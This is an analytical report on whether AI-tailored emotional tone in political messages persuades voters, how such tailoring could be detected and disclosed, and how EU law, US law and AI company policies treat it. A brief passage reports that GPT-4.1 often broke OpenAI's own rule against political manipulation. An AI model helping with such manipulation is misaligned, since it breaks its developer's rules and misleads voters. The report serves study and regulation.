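The same kind of arithmetic shows how much tailoring might add. Suppose the campaign for Measure 12 emails a million voters, and a model tailors the message to each of them. Suppose also that 5 percent read it, that tailoring adds 0.43 points to its effect on readers, as personal data did in the British chatbot experiments, and that 40 percent of this lasts a month. Compared with sending everyone a generic message, the average shift across the list is

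$$0.05 \times 0.43 \times 0.40 = 0.0086 \text{ points.}$$

If each point of average support meant that one voter in 100 switched to yes, this would be 86 people out of a million. Different assumptions give very different answers:

| Changed assumption | Average shift across the list (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0086 |
| People vote at once, so nothing fades | 0.0215 |
| Half the recipients read the message | 0.086 |
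| Tailoring adds 1.5 points, about the most the role-play experiment allows | 0.030 |
| Tailoring adds 9 points, as in the meta-analysis of matching | 0.18 |
| Tailoring costs 1.37 points, as in the GPT-4 microtargeting experiment | −0.027 |

The original 0.43 may well be too high for an email, because it comes from conversations with paid participants and covers all kinds of personalisation, not just tone. The 40 percent is reasonable for a whole message. In the tuition experiment, about 38 percent of the effect on the tuition question remained after five weeks, as did 57 percent of the effect on a broader set of questions. But these figures don't show whether the extra effect of tailoring fades at the same rate.

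The number of readers matters more than the tailoring. If the generic message moves readers by 6 points, sending it to the same list produces an average shift of 0.12 points after a month, about 14 times what tailoring adds. The campaign could match the benefit of tailoring by raising the share of people who read the generic message from 5 to about 5.4 percent, perhaps with a better subject line.

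*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that studies find AI extremely persuasive but that there is no evidence of this outside those studies, and concludes that the ability has not carried over to the real world. This is a good argument against very large effects. But nobody could see a shift of 0.0086 points, or even 0.18, in an election result, so the lack of visible effects cannot show whether tailoring has a small effect.

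### Attention, donations and turnout

The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to read both versions, but an emotional tone might change that. If 6 percent read the tailored message and 5 percent read the generic one, the benefit of tailoring rises from 0.0086 to 0.034 points, mostly because more people see the argument. Experiments that show every participant a message cannot detect this difference. An emotional tone could also make people less likely to read the message. One Ohio voter told NPR that getting up to five political texts a day made her "super, super annoyed", and emotional texts might annoy her more.

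Campaigns use emotion to prompt action as well as to change opinions. AEI's *ai chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes how campaign emails, texts and robocalls try to provoke feelings such as fear, anger and hope so that people will donate, sign a letter or vote. Someone who already supports Measure 12 at 95 out of 100 can hardly become more favourable, but could still give $50 or vote instead of staying at home. In UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), the political scientist Michael Tesler expects that if AI improves microtargeting, it will help campaigns get people out to vote.

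Suppose an angry version of the Measure 12 email persuaded one in 200 of its 50,000 readers to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home. That would produce 250 extra votes, about three times as many as the 86 people in the original calculation, and an opinion scale would not measure any of them. The one-in-200 rate is invented, and the existing evidence on actions is about AI persuasion in general. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which also compared chatbots with champion debaters, reports that its chatbots were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. This shows that models can get people to act, but not that matching the reader's tone would make them better at it.

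A campaign could test this fairly cheaply by randomly sending supporters either an angry or a neutral version of the same email, then using state voter files to see who voted. But if half the supporters normally vote and 5 percent read the email, a 0.5 percentage point increase in turnout among readers would raise turnout across the list by only 0.025 points. Detecting that reliably would take tens of millions of people in each group.

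## Detecting tailored messages and telling readers about them

A voter who gets the angry Measure 12 leaflet cannot tell from it that a neighbour got the hopeful one. Both leaflets are accurate, and either could come from a campaign that sends everyone the same leaflet. Tailoring means matching messages to recipients, so people can usually detect it only by collecting the different versions and comparing who got which.

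In September 2024, the Future Coalition PAC, a Republican-aligned group, provided an unusually clear example of tailoring when it ran two ads on Facebook and Instagram. One thanked Kamala Harris for standing with Israel, and the other accused her of secretly campaigning on pro-Palestinian beliefs. *A Case for Regulating Political Microtargeting* (Davis, 2025) reports that the first ad went entirely to Michigan, the swing state with the most Arab American voters, and the second almost entirely to Pennsylvania, the swing state with the highest proportion of Jewish voters. Either ad would have looked like ordinary campaigning to someone who hadn't seen the other.

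That case was easy to spot because the two advertisements contradicted each other. When a campaign changes only the tone, all the versions state the same facts, so an investigator has to look for a statistical pattern.

### Authorship, emotion and tailoring

Software that recognises AI-written text does not detect tailoring, because a model can write one leaflet for a whole county and a human copywriter can write a different one for each party's supporters. Readers are also poor at recognising AI writing. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), some participants read AI-written policy messages with no author named. Of these, 39 percent thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

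An emotion classifier can measure how angry a leaflet is, but that doesn't show whether the leaflet was tailored. A campaign may send the same angry leaflet to everyone, or write a calm one for readers it expects to dislike drama.

Software can look for tailoring in a single message by comparing the message with its reader. Carrella and colleagues describe software that estimates a person's openness to experience from what they read online, then estimates the level of openness each advertisement should appeal to. If the match seems "too good to be true", the software can warn the reader. But many ordinary advertisements suit somebody by accident. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 advertisements a person sees are tailored, and the software flags 9 of them. If it also flags 20 percent of the other 990, it will raise 198 false alarms, and fewer than one warning in 20 will be correct.

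People can also learn to spot tailored messages themselves. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* reports an experiment in which people who first received information about their own personality became better at recognising advertisements aimed at it. The experiment did not measure whether this made the advertisements less persuasive.

### Tone in the 2024 presidential campaign

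For a bachelor's thesis at the University of Chicago, Davis looked for this kind of pattern in 120,712 advertisements from the last nine weeks of the 2024 presidential race. They came from the Ad Library, Meta's public archive of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Donald Trump's campaign placed 17,235, Harris's placed 51,988, and outside groups placed the rest. GPT-4o read up to 500 characters of each caption and labelled its main tone as fearful, angry, hopeful, patriotic or neutral. Davis then estimated how often each tone was shown to different kinds of users.

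| Advertiser and tone | Share of views in swing states | Share of views in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Trump campaign, fearful | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Harris campaign, fearful | 17.5% | 4.6% |
| Harris campaign, angry | 20.5% | 6.9% |
| Outside groups, angry | 29.8% | 11.9% |

Swing-state voters apparently saw more fear and anger, but this does not show that campaigns chose a tone to suit them, because the topics also differed. Democracy was the main theme in 29.5 percent of the Trump campaign's ad views in swing states and only about 6 percent elsewhere, and warnings about democracy tend to sound fearful. Davis suggests that ads outside the swing states served largely to raise money and keep the candidates visible. The campaigns may therefore have chosen topics and purposes for each state, and the tone may have followed from those choices.

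Meta also influences who sees an advertisement, because its system learns which users respond and narrows the audience accordingly. If a campaign offered one angry advertisement to everybody, it could still reach mostly people who react to anger. The Ad Library records who saw an advertisement, but not whom the campaign asked Meta to show it to.

Davis also reports differences by gender and age, and the age differences are much larger. Among people aged 45 to 64, 97 percent of the Trump campaign's views were supposedly fearful. This group received about 41 percent of the campaign's views, so at least 39 percent of all its views would have to be fearful. Yet the state figures put the fearful share at 13.4 percent or lower in every state, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right. The state figures for the Harris campaign's views also add up to 4.2 billion, although the thesis elsewhere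 gives the total as 2.3 billion. Because of these inconsistencies, the thesis is more useful for showing how to audit tone than for its measurements.

The archive limits what anyone could find this way. Its downloadable files contain captions but not the words in images or videos, and 13 percent of the advertisements had no information about their audience (23 percent for the Trump campaign). Where the archive describes an audience, it gives only age, gender and region. It omits party, which an auditor would most need to know to check whether Democrats and Republicans get different tones.

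### Asking models to write for different groups

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by generating the messages. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked GPT-4o and models from Meta and Mistral to write short climate messages for men or women in four age groups. Each prompt specified whether the message should support fossil fuels or clean energy. A simple version of the test gave only this position and the reader's gender and age. A more realistic version added a region and a theme, such as patriotism or the economy.

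Islam compared the messages' vocabulary, formality and emotions, and scored how assertive each one was:

$$\text{PBI} = \frac{H-L}{H+L} + \frac{C-D}{C+D} + 0.1\,I$$

PBI stands for Persuasion Bias Index. $H$ and $L$ count verbs that suggest high and low agency, $C$ counts words of certainty such as "will" and "must", $D$ counts hedges such as "might", and $I$ counts commands. Suppose a Measure 12 leaflet for men has 6 high-agency verbs, 2 low-agency verbs, 3 words of certainty, 1 hedge and 2 commands. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. If a leaflet for women has 4 verbs of each kind, 2 words of certainty, 2 hedges and 1 command, it scores 0.1.

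The models tended to write more assertively for men and young people, and more warmly and with more hedging for women and older people. These differences grew when the prompt included a theme and region. Messages for men scored higher on the index, while differences in the score by age varied between models.

No readers took part, so despite its name, the index measures assertive wording rather than persuasion. Messages built on stereotypes could easily be less persuasive, as badly matched messages were in several of the experiments with real readers.

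The simple version of the test produced only 48 messages, one for each combination of model, gender, age group and position. A model that gets the same request twice will usually write two different messages, so one message per combination is too few to separate the effect of the reader's age from ordinary variation. Islam considered these samples too small to compare style or assertiveness, and used them only to study word choice.

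Islam's audit comes closer to measuring emotional tailoring than Davis's, because it holds the position constant and compares emotions within the same theme. But it tests gender and age, not party, and it shows only what models write when a researcher prompts them. A campaign may use different prompts or edit the output.

### Telling tailoring from chance

To detect tailored tone in a real campaign, an auditor needs all the versions of a message, information about who received each one, and an estimate of how much tone would vary without tailoring. Shuffling the recipients across versions in the data is a simple way to get that estimate.

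Suppose an auditor has 50 different emails sent to party A's voters and 50 sent to party B's. Thirty of party A's are angry, but only 20 of party B's. The auditor mixes all 100 together, deals them randomly into two piles of 50, counts the angry ones in each and repeats this thousands of times. The piles will differ by 10 or more angry emails about 7 percent of the time, so the original gap is only weak evidence of a pattern. With 500 emails for each party, a difference as large as 60 percent versus 40 percent would almost never arise by chance.

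An auditor could compare the whole mix of emotions by replacing the count of angry emails with the distance measure that He and colleagues used for tweets. The auditor should also compare only messages on the same topic. Otherwise, a campaign that writes to one party about crime and to the other about parks will seem to tailor its tone, even if it writes about each subject the same way to everyone.

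Texts, emails and private chats are much harder to audit, because the Ad Library covers only advertisements on Meta's platforms. The sender and recipient have copies, as do some of the companies that carry the messages, but no outsider can download them all. A chatbot may not even have a fixed set of versions, since the model writes a new reply each time, so an auditor would want to see the chatbot's instructions. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, an auditor would have learned far more from the hidden instruction than from any single conversation.

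Auditors who can't see a campaign's instructions to its language model could ask volunteers to forward the political messages they receive. They could also pose as different kinds of voters and ask the campaign's chatbot the same questions. Posing as voters would work if the chatbot relies on what people tell it, but not if the campaign looks up the auditors' phone numbers in a voter file.

### Warning readers about a good match

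Even if somebody could detect tailoring reliably, telling readers about it might not help them much. Carrella and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 people, who had all scored especially high or low on openness to experience. Each person rated 15 real political advertisements from Facebook, ten suited to their own end of the scale and five to the other end. Half of the ten came with a pop-up that the reader had to close. In the last two experiments, the pop-up said that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

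Readers gave the well-matched advertisements higher ratings than the others, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column of the table compares the effect of the warning with the size of that advantage:

| Experiment | Advantage of a good match | Drop caused by the warning | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666 people | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 432 people | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 669 people | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

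Only the drop of 0.063 was statistically significant, and only barely. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings made no practical difference, because all three drops were well below 0.126, the largest difference they counted as negligible. But 0.126 is more than half the advantage of a good match in each experiment, so a warning could remove most of that advantage and still count as useless. Combining the three experiments gives a drop of about 0.04 (confidence interval 0.003 to 0.08), roughly a quarter of the advantage. The warnings probably helped slightly, but not nearly enough to cancel the advantage.

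Carrella and colleagues suggest that some readers may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. The warning may also have caused little alarm because participants knew the researchers had learned their personality from a survey they had agreed to take. People object more when a company infers personality from their online behaviour.

The experiments measured ratings, so they do not show whether the warnings affected anyone's political opinions. Although the pop-up described tailoring, the researchers had picked the advertisements from 1,552 existing ones, none written for the people who saw them.

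### Labelling a message as AI-written

Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions in a study that showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing prescription drugs. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest received no information about the author.

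The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Messages with an AI label worked about as well as messages with no label (a difference of 0.11 points, confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). They moved opinion 1.04 points less than messages with a human label, but this difference could easily be chance (confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the AI label but not a modest one, since the label could have removed up to about 18 percent of the persuasive effect compared with no label.

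Of the people who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, so the labels' failure was not due to people ignoring them. Among those who believed the labels, the gap between AI and human authors grew to 1.82 points and was close to statistical significance. Older participants clearly responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

Gallegos and colleagues used factual messages, corrected the errors in them, and chose policies that few people hold strong views on. They expect labels might matter more if AI persuasion becomes more personal or microtargeted. Their label also called the model an expert, which is more favorable than most labels would be.

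Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested blunter labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label "AI-generated" made people think headlines were less accurate and made them less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Gallegos and colleagues found neither effect for their policy messages. The word "expert" in their label may explain the difference, or readers may rely more on the source when judging a headline because it gives them no argument to judge.

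In a notice to readers, information about the author seems to matter more than a mention of AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a chatbot became less persuasive after a warning that it might favour the other party, but not after a general warning about biased AI. Learning that the pipe manufacturer paid for the Measure 12 leaflet might give a reader reason to doubt that 4,000 homes have lead pipes, whereas learning that a machine wrote it gives no particular reason to doubt the claim.

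### What people think of the sender

A label can hurt a campaign even if it leaves the message just as persuasive. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK named a political issue that mattered to them. They then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to contact them through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The stated purpose was either to inform them or to change their mind.

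The table shows how much each disclosure shifted people's answers on seven-point scales:

| Answer | AI instead of a human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| Finds the outreach acceptable | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Feels it threatens their freedom | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| Would avoid future campaign contact | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.56 |
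| Thinks worse of the organisation | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.40 |

Of the effects on willingness to take part, only the −0.23 was statistically significant. People disapproved of AI outreach and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but were just as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a person. They felt much more threatened when they learned that the campaign wanted to change their mind than when they learned that it used AI. Telling readers that a message is meant to persuade them might therefore put them on guard more than telling them that AI wrote it.

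Disclosing both the use of AI and the intent to persuade did not compound the damage. In the UK, the penalty for using AI was smaller on some measures when the campaign also admitted that it wanted to persuade. Participants judged a description and had no conversation, so the experiment does not show whether their disapproval would have made them harder to persuade. It does show that disclosure hurts a campaign's reputation, which gives campaigns a reason to keep quiet about using AI.

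### Labels and the feeling of being understood

Labels have clearer effects when people want emotional support. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) compared AI-written and human-written replies and separately varied who recipients thought had written them. The AI replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate.

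Rubin and colleagues found much the same in nine studies with 6,282 people, published as *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). AI wrote all the replies, but people found them more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This makes sense, because an AI can plausibly recognise that someone is sad, but a reader who knows it is an AI has good reason to doubt that it feels sad too.

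More recent experiments have found smaller or less consistent effects. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had students exchange increasingly personal answers with a partner for 15 minutes. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, some by people and some by a language model. Students who thought their partner was an AI reported an average closeness of 3.72 afterwards, compared with 4.17 for those who thought it was human. They also wrote shorter answers. Still, they felt considerably closer to the supposed AI at the end than at the start.

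Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran two experiments on labels that attributed relationship advice to a person or an AI. In one, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect. It may have been too easy to miss, since the researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants for failing to remember their instructions. In the other, with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page with a picture of a person or a robot. There, the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality and of how much the author seemed to share the reader's feelings.

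Festor and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a general bias against AI-labelled advice. That may be too strong, because they used a stricter threshold for significance than most studies. In the second experiment, the AI label also made the author seem to understand the reader less and care less, and both results would have passed the usual threshold.

These results suggest that labels weaken emotional rapport more than they weaken arguments. But people who read medical advice penalised an AI label just as heavily for reliability as for empathy, as Reis, Reis and Kunde found in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024). The table puts the effects on a common scale, using the standard deviation of 25 points assumed for Measure 12 to convert the policy result:

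| What people judged | Drop with an AI label instead of a human one (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| How far relationship advice showed shared feelings | 0.21 |
| Overall quality of relationship advice | 0.26 |
| Closeness to a conversation partner | about 0.25 |
| Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 |
| Reliability of medical advice | 0.28 |
| Support for a policy after reading a message | about 0.04 |

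The policy result differs from the others, and it is also the only one that measures people's opinions on policy rather than their judgement of the text or its author. The studies of emotional support may have found larger effects because they asked people what they thought of the reply. If Gallegos and colleagues had asked readers to rate the warmth of their messages, the AI label might have lowered those ratings too.

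Evidence on how AI labels affect other kinds of persuasion is mixed. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for this. It also describes an experiment with 554 people, in which conversations with a language model weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human. Gallegos and colleagues cite research in which labels did not significantly change how persuasive conversations with AI were.

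It is still plausible that labels weaken emotional appeals the most. The angry Measure 12 leaflet includes the line "we are sick of waiting", and a reader who learns that a model wrote it may wonder who "we" are. The neutral leaflet only gives the cost of the pipes. None of these experiments tested this directly by putting the same label on an emotional and a neutral version of one political message and then measuring opinions.

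### Disclosing the choice of tone

No published experiment seems to have told readers that a sender chose a message's emotional tone to suit them. The pop-up about a "style tailored to appeal to you" comes closest, but that message was matched to the reader's personality. Authorship labels don't disclose tailoring, so a voter can know that a model wrote the leaflet without suspecting that other voters got a different one.

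An experiment could test this by giving voters the angry leaflet with a note saying that the campaign sends this version to their party and a hopeful one to the other party. Some voters could also see both leaflets side by side, a comparison that a single reader normally cannot make. To find out whether the note cancels the benefit of tailoring, the researchers would need to compare support for Measure 12 among voters who got the angry leaflet with the note, the angry leaflet without it, or the neutral leaflet.

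The effect of a warning note is hard to predict. Andrews and colleagues found that people see expressions of fear and sadness as less authentic even without a warning, so a note might only tell many readers what they already suspect. But it could also work better than the personality warnings did, because readers may mind a campaign faking anger more than they mind it guessing their taste in advertisements.

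## Laws and company rules on tailored political messages

No law in the EU or the United States appears to require a campaign to tell readers that it chose a message's emotional tone to suit them. The laws that apply deal with who paid for a message, how the sender picked its readers, and whether it contains a fake voice or image. Companies that provide language models have their own rules, mostly against deception.

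Suppose the campaign for Measure 12 has a model write two versions of its message. Party A's voters get the angry leaflet, and party B's voters get an anxious one that opens, "Do you know what is in your child's glass of water?" Both give the same accurate facts about the lead pipes and the $6 a month, and name the campaign that paid for them.

### The EU's rules on political advertising

If the vote took place in an EU country and the campaign ran both versions as online advertisements, the campaign would have to follow *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024). The regulation covers advertising about elections, referendums and legislation, down to the local level. It has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission.

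Each advertisement needs a label stating that it is political, who paid for it, which vote it concerns and whether the sponsor targeted it. The label must also direct readers to a longer transparency notice, covering details such as the amount spent. For a targeted advertisement, this information must include the groups the sponsor aimed at, the kinds of personal data it used, and any use of AI to target or deliver the advertisement. A reader of the angry version could therefore learn that the campaign targeted people like her, but not that a model wrote the text or that party B's voters got an anxious version.

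These notices might be more useful to auditors than to readers. They are supposed to show whom each sponsor targeted, so an auditor could compare the tone of advertisements aimed at different groups. The Meta archive that Davis used did not show whom sponsors targeted.

The limits on personal data are a bigger obstacle to the campaign. A sponsor may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if it collected the data directly from the person and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, the regulation bans profiling that uses sensitive data. EU law counts political opinions as sensitive, along with religion, ethnicity and health. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, such as by predicting what they like. Software that infers which party a person supports and then shows them a matching advertisement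 is profiling them. Sponsors that break the rules risk fines of up to 6 percent of their annual income or budget.

The regulation thus lets the campaign write both versions but bans the most obvious way of delivering them. The campaign could still buy space for the angry version on websites popular with party A's supporters, as long as it used no data about individual visitors. It could also print both versions and have volunteers hand them out in different neighbourhoods, because the limits on targeting apply only online. A party may also email the angry version to all its members and subscribers, but it may not use personal data such as their age or income to decide who gets that version and who gets the anxious one.

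Google responded to the new rules by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU. Meta made the same announcement in July 2025 and blamed the rules. The encyclopedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* lists other objections, including a very broad definition of political advertising and a lack of technical guidance. Some groups feared that the rules would discourage speech about subjects such as abortion or domestic violence when it touched on legislation. The complaint about guidance seems fair, since Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* shows that the Commission published its guidelines only two days before the rules took full effect.

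The withdrawal probably reduced targeted political advertising in Europe more than the rules alone would have. But campaigns can still use unpaid posts, group chats and their own mailing lists, where outsiders can see much less of what they send.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, looks more directly relevant because Article 5 bans manipulative AI. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. It has several conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

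- The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The campaign cannot defend itself just by saying it meant no harm, because the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*).

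The angry leaflet could meet the third condition fairly easily, because any message that changes a vote leads to a decision the voter would not otherwise have made. The second condition is much harder to meet. Anger may make a reader less careful, but the leaflet states the price and the number of homes, and she has until election day to think it over. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a leaflet when a person chose the tone, approved the text and sent it. A chatbot that plays on someone's fears over a long conversation fits the wording better.

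The harm condition is probably the greatest obstacle to using the ban against political messages. The Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly as damage to people's health or finances. Voting for new water pipes after reading an emotional leaflet doesn't damage a voter's health, and a cost of $6 a month probably isn't significant financial harm. A large campaign of this kind might damage democracy, but nobody could easily show that a particular voter suffered significant harm from it.

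The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. In the Commission's view, manipulation mostly works covertly and undermines people's ability to choose for themselves. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it. The guidelines treat highly persuasive messages tailored with personal data as a possible form of manipulation, but these are prohibited only if they also meet the harm condition.

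By this standard, the two leaflets are mostly lawful persuasion, because they are accurate and openly argue for a yes vote. Neither reveals that the campaign tailored its tone to the reader, and the guidelines don't make clear how much this omission matters. The guidelines also don't bind the courts. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes their purpose as promoting consistent application of the Act.

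Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Supporting a party is not a vulnerability in this sense. The campaign would be more likely to violate this ban if it sent the anxious version only to elderly people and used it to sell them overpriced water filters.

### Disclosing AI-written text in the EU

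Article 50 of the AI Act requires some disclosure, and most of it has applied since August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images and sound in a way that software can detect. (A July 2026 amendment to the Act gave systems already on the market a few more months to add these marks.)

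Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Campaign staff would normally read both leaflets before printing them, so neither would need an AI label. This exception would be harder to use for a million individually written emails, because nobody could read them all. Even if the emails were labelled, the label would disclose only that AI wrote them, and such labels don't seem to make political messages much less persuasive.

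Article 50 also requires notice when a system infers people's emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice. It does not require a campaign to tell voters that it guessed their mood from their posts.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems could eventually matter more. They cover AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, which seems to include a chatbot built to argue for Measure 12. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The rules exempt tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. It is less clear whether they cover a general writing assistant that a campaign uses to draft leaflets, because its developer did not build it to influence votes. The July amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to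 December 2, 2027.

### Deepfake laws in the United States

American campaigns can tailor messages to voters' party registration, which the EU regulation prevents. Many states record this registration and let campaigns obtain the list, so the Measure 12 campaign could send each party's voters their own version of the leaflet. State law would generally require the campaign to state on the leaflets who paid for them.

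More than half of the states have also passed laws on AI in political advertising. Lawmakers wrote most of them with deepfakes in mind, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio of real people:

| State law | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Texas (2019) | Video that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen |
| Washington (2023) | Manipulated images, audio or video of a candidate |
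| Florida (2024) | Images, audio, video and other digital content that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen |
| New York (2024) | Realistic images, audio, video or text depicting events that did not happen |

Of these laws, only New York's mentions text, and it applies only to text that depicts a made-up or significantly altered event. It might cover an invented transcript of a meeting where county officials laughed about the pipes. Nothing in the angry leaflet is made up, so none of the four laws would apply to it.

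A California law in force since 2019 covers ordinary text. It bans using an undisclosed bot to deceive people online in order to influence their vote. A campaign chatbot posing as a worried neighbour could break this law, but the law doesn't restrict emotional tone, so a chatbot that disclosed it was a bot could send equally anxious messages. The law covers bots on websites and apps, so it may not apply to conversations by text message, which is how campaigns used chatbots in 2026.

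Federal agencies have done little about AI-written text. After voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls. Callers therefore generally need consent to use them. In July 2024 the commission proposed that broadcasters disclose AI-generated images, audio and video in political advertisements, but not text. Two months later, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for a candidate applies whatever technology someone uses.

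An older federal rule requires a political committee that sends more than 500 "substantially similar" emails in a federal race to state in them who paid. The rule clearly applies if the emails differ only in details such as the recipient's name or occupation. If a model wrote every email from scratch, with a different argument and tone each time, a campaign might claim that no 500 of them were similar enough. Regulators would probably reject that argument if all the emails asked for a vote for the same candidate, but the rule was presumably written with form letters in mind.

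A direct state ban on emotional tailoring would almost certainly run into the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than most other kinds. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds. A state will have even more trouble banning a factually accurate leaflet meant to make readers angry than banning a fake video of a candidate.

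### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind forbid

Companies don't face this constitutional problem, so they can refuse to write political messages that a government could not ban. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" among the rules in February 2025. The October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also said that the company would not allow "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or the undermining of human autonomy.

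OpenAI has revised its Model Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes the latest version as organised around five values, including human agency. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and found that the company's red lines, including the one on manipulation, had not changed.

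How much these statements affect the Measure 12 campaign's two leaflets depends on whether tailoring a message's tone counts as manipulation. OpenAI's usage policies in October 2025 were clearer. They barred political campaigning and lobbying altogether, so the campaign could not use OpenAI's models even for the neutral leaflet.

Models also do not always follow written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' published rules, using other models as judges. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 percent of the time on average, but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. Newer models may do better, but a rule this vague is hard to follow consistently because the model has to decide whether a request for a leaflet meant to make readers anxious is manipulation, usually without knowing who will read it.

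OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 to manage severe risks from powerful models, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec and usage rules.

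Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new category covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. A model that makes a leaflet on water pipes slightly more persuasive falls far short of that threshold. Both frameworks concern what a model can do, so a campaign that uses an ordinary model to write in two tones would not trigger either.

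### Anthropic's narrower rules on campaigns

Anthropic originally banned all campaign and lobbying content but has loosened its rules in two steps. In August 2025, it said the ban had also blocked legitimate uses such as civic education and political writing, and narrowed it to activity that was deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters. By April 2026, Anthropic was counting requests for campaign content as legitimate in its election tests.

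The second change took effect on November 12, 2026. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. The old rule would probably have stopped a campaign from giving Claude voters' records and asking for a different email for each person. It was less clear whether the rule covered two leaflets for two parties.

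Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now focuses on deception. It bans fake accounts, hidden sponsors, false information about candidates or policies, and messages to voters that conceal that they are automated. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company gathered many of these rules into a new section after finding that governments, state media and private firms had used Claude to operate fake news sites and social media accounts. The two leaflets break none of these rules because they name their sponsor and state true facts.

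The policy also bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". This closely resembles Article 5 of the AI Act but does not require significant harm, so it could apply to more political messages. A campaign could still argue that an angry tone does not impair anyone's decision-making. Whether the ban applies would then depend on what counts as manipulative, as it does with OpenAI's rules.

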